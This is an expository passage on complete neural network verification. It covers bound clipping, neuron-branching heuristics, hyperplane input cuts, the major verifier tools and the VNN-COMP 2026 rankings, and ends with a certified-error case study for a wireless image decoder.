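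With a single constraint, complete clipping finds the best multiplier β exactly. The bound is piecewise linear in β, with breakpoints where an input's coefficient passes through zero, so the verifier only has to sort the breakpoints and find the peak. With several constraints, complete clipping adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues compared their GPU procedure for this with the linear programming solver Gurobi, which they stopped after ten iterations. The two had similar accuracy, but Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round and the GPU procedure took 0.0028 seconds.

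### When a looser bound is faster

If a tighter bound lets every branch of the search stop one split earlier, the number of final cases halves, so the bound saves time only if it takes less than twice as long to compute. The same trade-off explains why α-CROWN beat linear programs in Xu and colleagues' experiments despite examining more cases.

Zhou and colleagues measured it on three benchmark sets that verifiers usually handle by splitting the inputs. The sets cover the stability of neural controllers, aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), and components of computer systems, such as learned database indexes.

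| Method | Controllers: cases | Time | ACAS Xu: cases | Time | Computer systems: cases | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s | 7.2 million | 281 s | 4.4 million | 1,581 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 66.4 million | 98 s | 2.6 million | 150 s | 2.3 million | 1,166 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s | 1.5 million | 169 s | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest cases but was fastest only on the controllers. There, each case took about 11 times as long as with relaxed clipping, but there were 12 times fewer of them. On the computer systems, it removed only 7% of the cases and took 2.6 times as long for each. (The times without clipping seem to come from the 2024 competition, so they may reflect different hardware.)

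On harder problems, a proof may finish only with the tighter method. One task was to prove that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours and 2.6 billion cases, while complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion cases. For a larger set of starting states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

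The gains were smaller on image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons. Of 200 CIFAR-100 queries, β-CROWN proved 119, and complete clipping raised this to 126. Adding the cuts from BICCOS raised it to 131. An attack found counterexamples to 32 of the 200 queries, so at most 168 could be proved.

### Choosing which neuron to split

The order of the splits also affects the number of cases. A common rule, BaBSR, scores each neuron from quantities the verifier has already computed. FSB instead tries promising splits and measures how much each improves the bound, which takes longer per decision.

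In March 2026, Li, Song and Li proposed DRG-BaB in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*. The method chooses which neuron to split by measuring the relaxation's error at the input where the failed bound is lowest. For each neuron whose upper line was used in the bound, it multiplies the gap between that line and ReLU at this input by the size of the neuron's coefficient. It then splits the neuron with the highest score.

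In Query 2, h1 and h2 have identical intervals and coefficients, so a rule based only on these cannot choose between them. The first bound, 0.5 − x1, is lowest at x1 = 1 for any x2, and Li and colleagues' formula gives x2 = −1. At that input, z1 = 0 and z2 = 2, so the chord of h1 is too high by 1 and the chord of h2 is exact. The method therefore splits h1. In the remaining "on" case, the lowest point is (1, 1), where the chord of h2 is too high by 1.

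The score ignores errors in the lower lines because α-CROWN can reduce them by adjusting the slopes, whereas only a split or tighter l and u can lower the chord. Li and colleagues tested this choice by including the lower-line errors in the score. On a CIFAR-10 network called Base, this raised the average number of branches from 578 to 43,855 for the queries that both versions solved.

The comparison with the older rules was less clear-cut. These are the mean numbers of branches and the mean times per query:

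| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 in 9.8 s | 8 in 7.1 s | 6 in 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 in 25.2 s | 52,884 in 30.9 s | 19,768 in 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 in 40.7 s | 48,757 in 29.4 s | 34,936 in 26.1 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 911 in 8.5 s | 996 in 9.6 s | 651 in 8.4 s |

DRG-BaB did worse than BaBSR on average on two of the four networks. On the Wide network, it was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the queries, but a few hard queries led to very large searches. FSB used the fewest branches on every network and was faster than DRG-BaB on three of them, so trying out the splits usually saved more time than it took.

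### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also split the range of an input in half. This suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five, but an image has far too many pixels to split one by one. Input splitting can fail even on very small networks. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives the example of a network like Bollig's, which computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 as x + ReLU(y − x).

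The chord again gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. Suppose the verifier repeatedly halves the range of x, each time keeping the half that contains x = 1. After n halvings the upper bound is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The neuron stays unstable because its switching line, y = x, still passes through the box.

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, cuts along that line instead. It rotates the input coordinates so that y − x becomes one of them, which turns the condition that the neuron is on into a limit on a single coordinate. The rotated box is larger than the region it encloses, so the bound is still 1.5 at first. DCut then repeats the analysis in the original coordinates with the neuron fixed as on. The output simplifies to y, so one cut completes the proof. On ACAS Xu, DCut needed up to two orders of magnitude fewer splits than ReluVal, which halves one input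 at a time. Unlike neuron splitting with exact bounds, DCut has no general guarantee of finishing.

### What the main tools relax, and when

α,β-CROWN optimises both α and β online. It adds cuts and clipping where they help, and for small networks it can hand the problem to an integer-programming solver, with l and u from α-CROWN.

NeuralSAT searches like a SAT solver, treating each neuron's on/off state as a true-or-false variable. It uses an abstraction of the network to check whether a violation is still possible under a given combination of states. If no violation is possible, NeuralSAT records a rule that excludes the same conflict elsewhere in the search.

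PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, as DeepZ does. PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ReLU networks. Its CPU version also accounts for rounding errors. CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time, and shrinks the input set around the inputs that might still violate the property.

NNV and nnenum use star sets, which resemble zonotopes whose noise symbols must also satisfy linear inequalities. These inequalities let a star set represent a triangle relaxation or the exact on or off case of a ReLU, but computing a neuron's bounds generally requires solving linear programs. NNV starts with a loose approximation, tries tighter ones if that fails, and uses exact analysis last. nnenum also switches between several levels of precision.

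Marabou, which did not enter the 2025 or 2026 competition, combines DeepPoly's offline rule with an exact search that descends from Reluplex.

### VNN-COMP 2026

The organisers presented the results of VNN-COMP 2026 in Lisbon on 24 July. Thirteen tools from eleven teams took part, and the regular track had 24 benchmark sets with 3,373 queries. The tools ran on rented machines of equal cost with different mixes of processors and GPUs. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine violation and lost 150 for an incorrect answer. The best tool on each set scored 100 and the others received a proportional share, so the highest possible total was 2,400. Tools earned no extra points for finishing before the time limit.

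| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 | Proofs | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,150 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,056 | 878 | 898 |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 | 665 | 544 | 1,007 |
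| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 489 | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 451 | 204 | 355 |

The 2025 places come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). That edition used the same point system on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmark sets. A set was "extended" if fewer than half of the teams had voted for it. Eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. NNV and nnenum would have swapped places under an alternative scoring scheme.

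Vibecheck, a new verifier in 2026, combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and slope optimisation with a branch-and-bound search on the GPU. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN were the only tools to prove any of the 68 true properties in the controller-stability set, and they proved all of them.

### Why the ranking does not isolate the relaxation

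SuperSimple comes closest to showing what relaxation achieves without splitting. It searches for a violation with an attack, then runs CROWN and α-CROWN once each. On a malware-classification set, it proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so splitting hardly mattered. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 and α,β-CROWN proved 139. On CIFAR-100, it proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127, but SuperSimple ran without a GPU and may have run out of time.

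The effects of the other differences between tools are harder to separate. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026. More than a third of the queries that α,β-CROWN solved had violations, which a good attack can find without any relaxation.

Penalties also changed the ranking. The organisers counted 94 of NeuralSAT's answers as incorrect, which reduced its score on two benchmark sets to zero. If it had left those queries unanswered, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished ahead of PyRAT. It also produced more proofs than PyRAT.

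The competition accepts a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so some of the accepted "proofs" are not proofs. SobolBox estimates the output range by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes the resulting claims as unsound, but it received credit for 115 of them on ACAS Xu. The same rule makes it hard to interpret how the tool ACT performed on a set of vision transformers. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 queries and α,β-CROWN for 123, which could mean that ACT has a better method or that it made an error nobody detected.

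### Certifying a wireless image receiver

Case splitting is most useful for yes-or-no questions. A single bound may be enough when the question is how large an error can become. In 2026, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* used bound propagation to compute an upper bound on the error of a neural network that reconstructs images from radio signals.

After the receiver corrects the signal, a small unknown rotation remains that affects every radio symbol equally. Giving each symbol its own interval would lose this dependency and allow the symbols to rotate by different angles. The paper instead adds a linear layer in front of the decoder, with two input variables that describe the shared rotation. This lowered the median certified error by up to 41%, from 0.46 to 0.27 on the largest decoder.

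The decoder also needed retraining to make it less sensitive to its input. For rotations of up to 10 degrees with the retrained decoder, intervals certified 19 cases as safe and the shared rotation certified 192. In a test with two real radio devices, the largest observed error across ten classes of images was 0.082, below the certified limit of 0.128.
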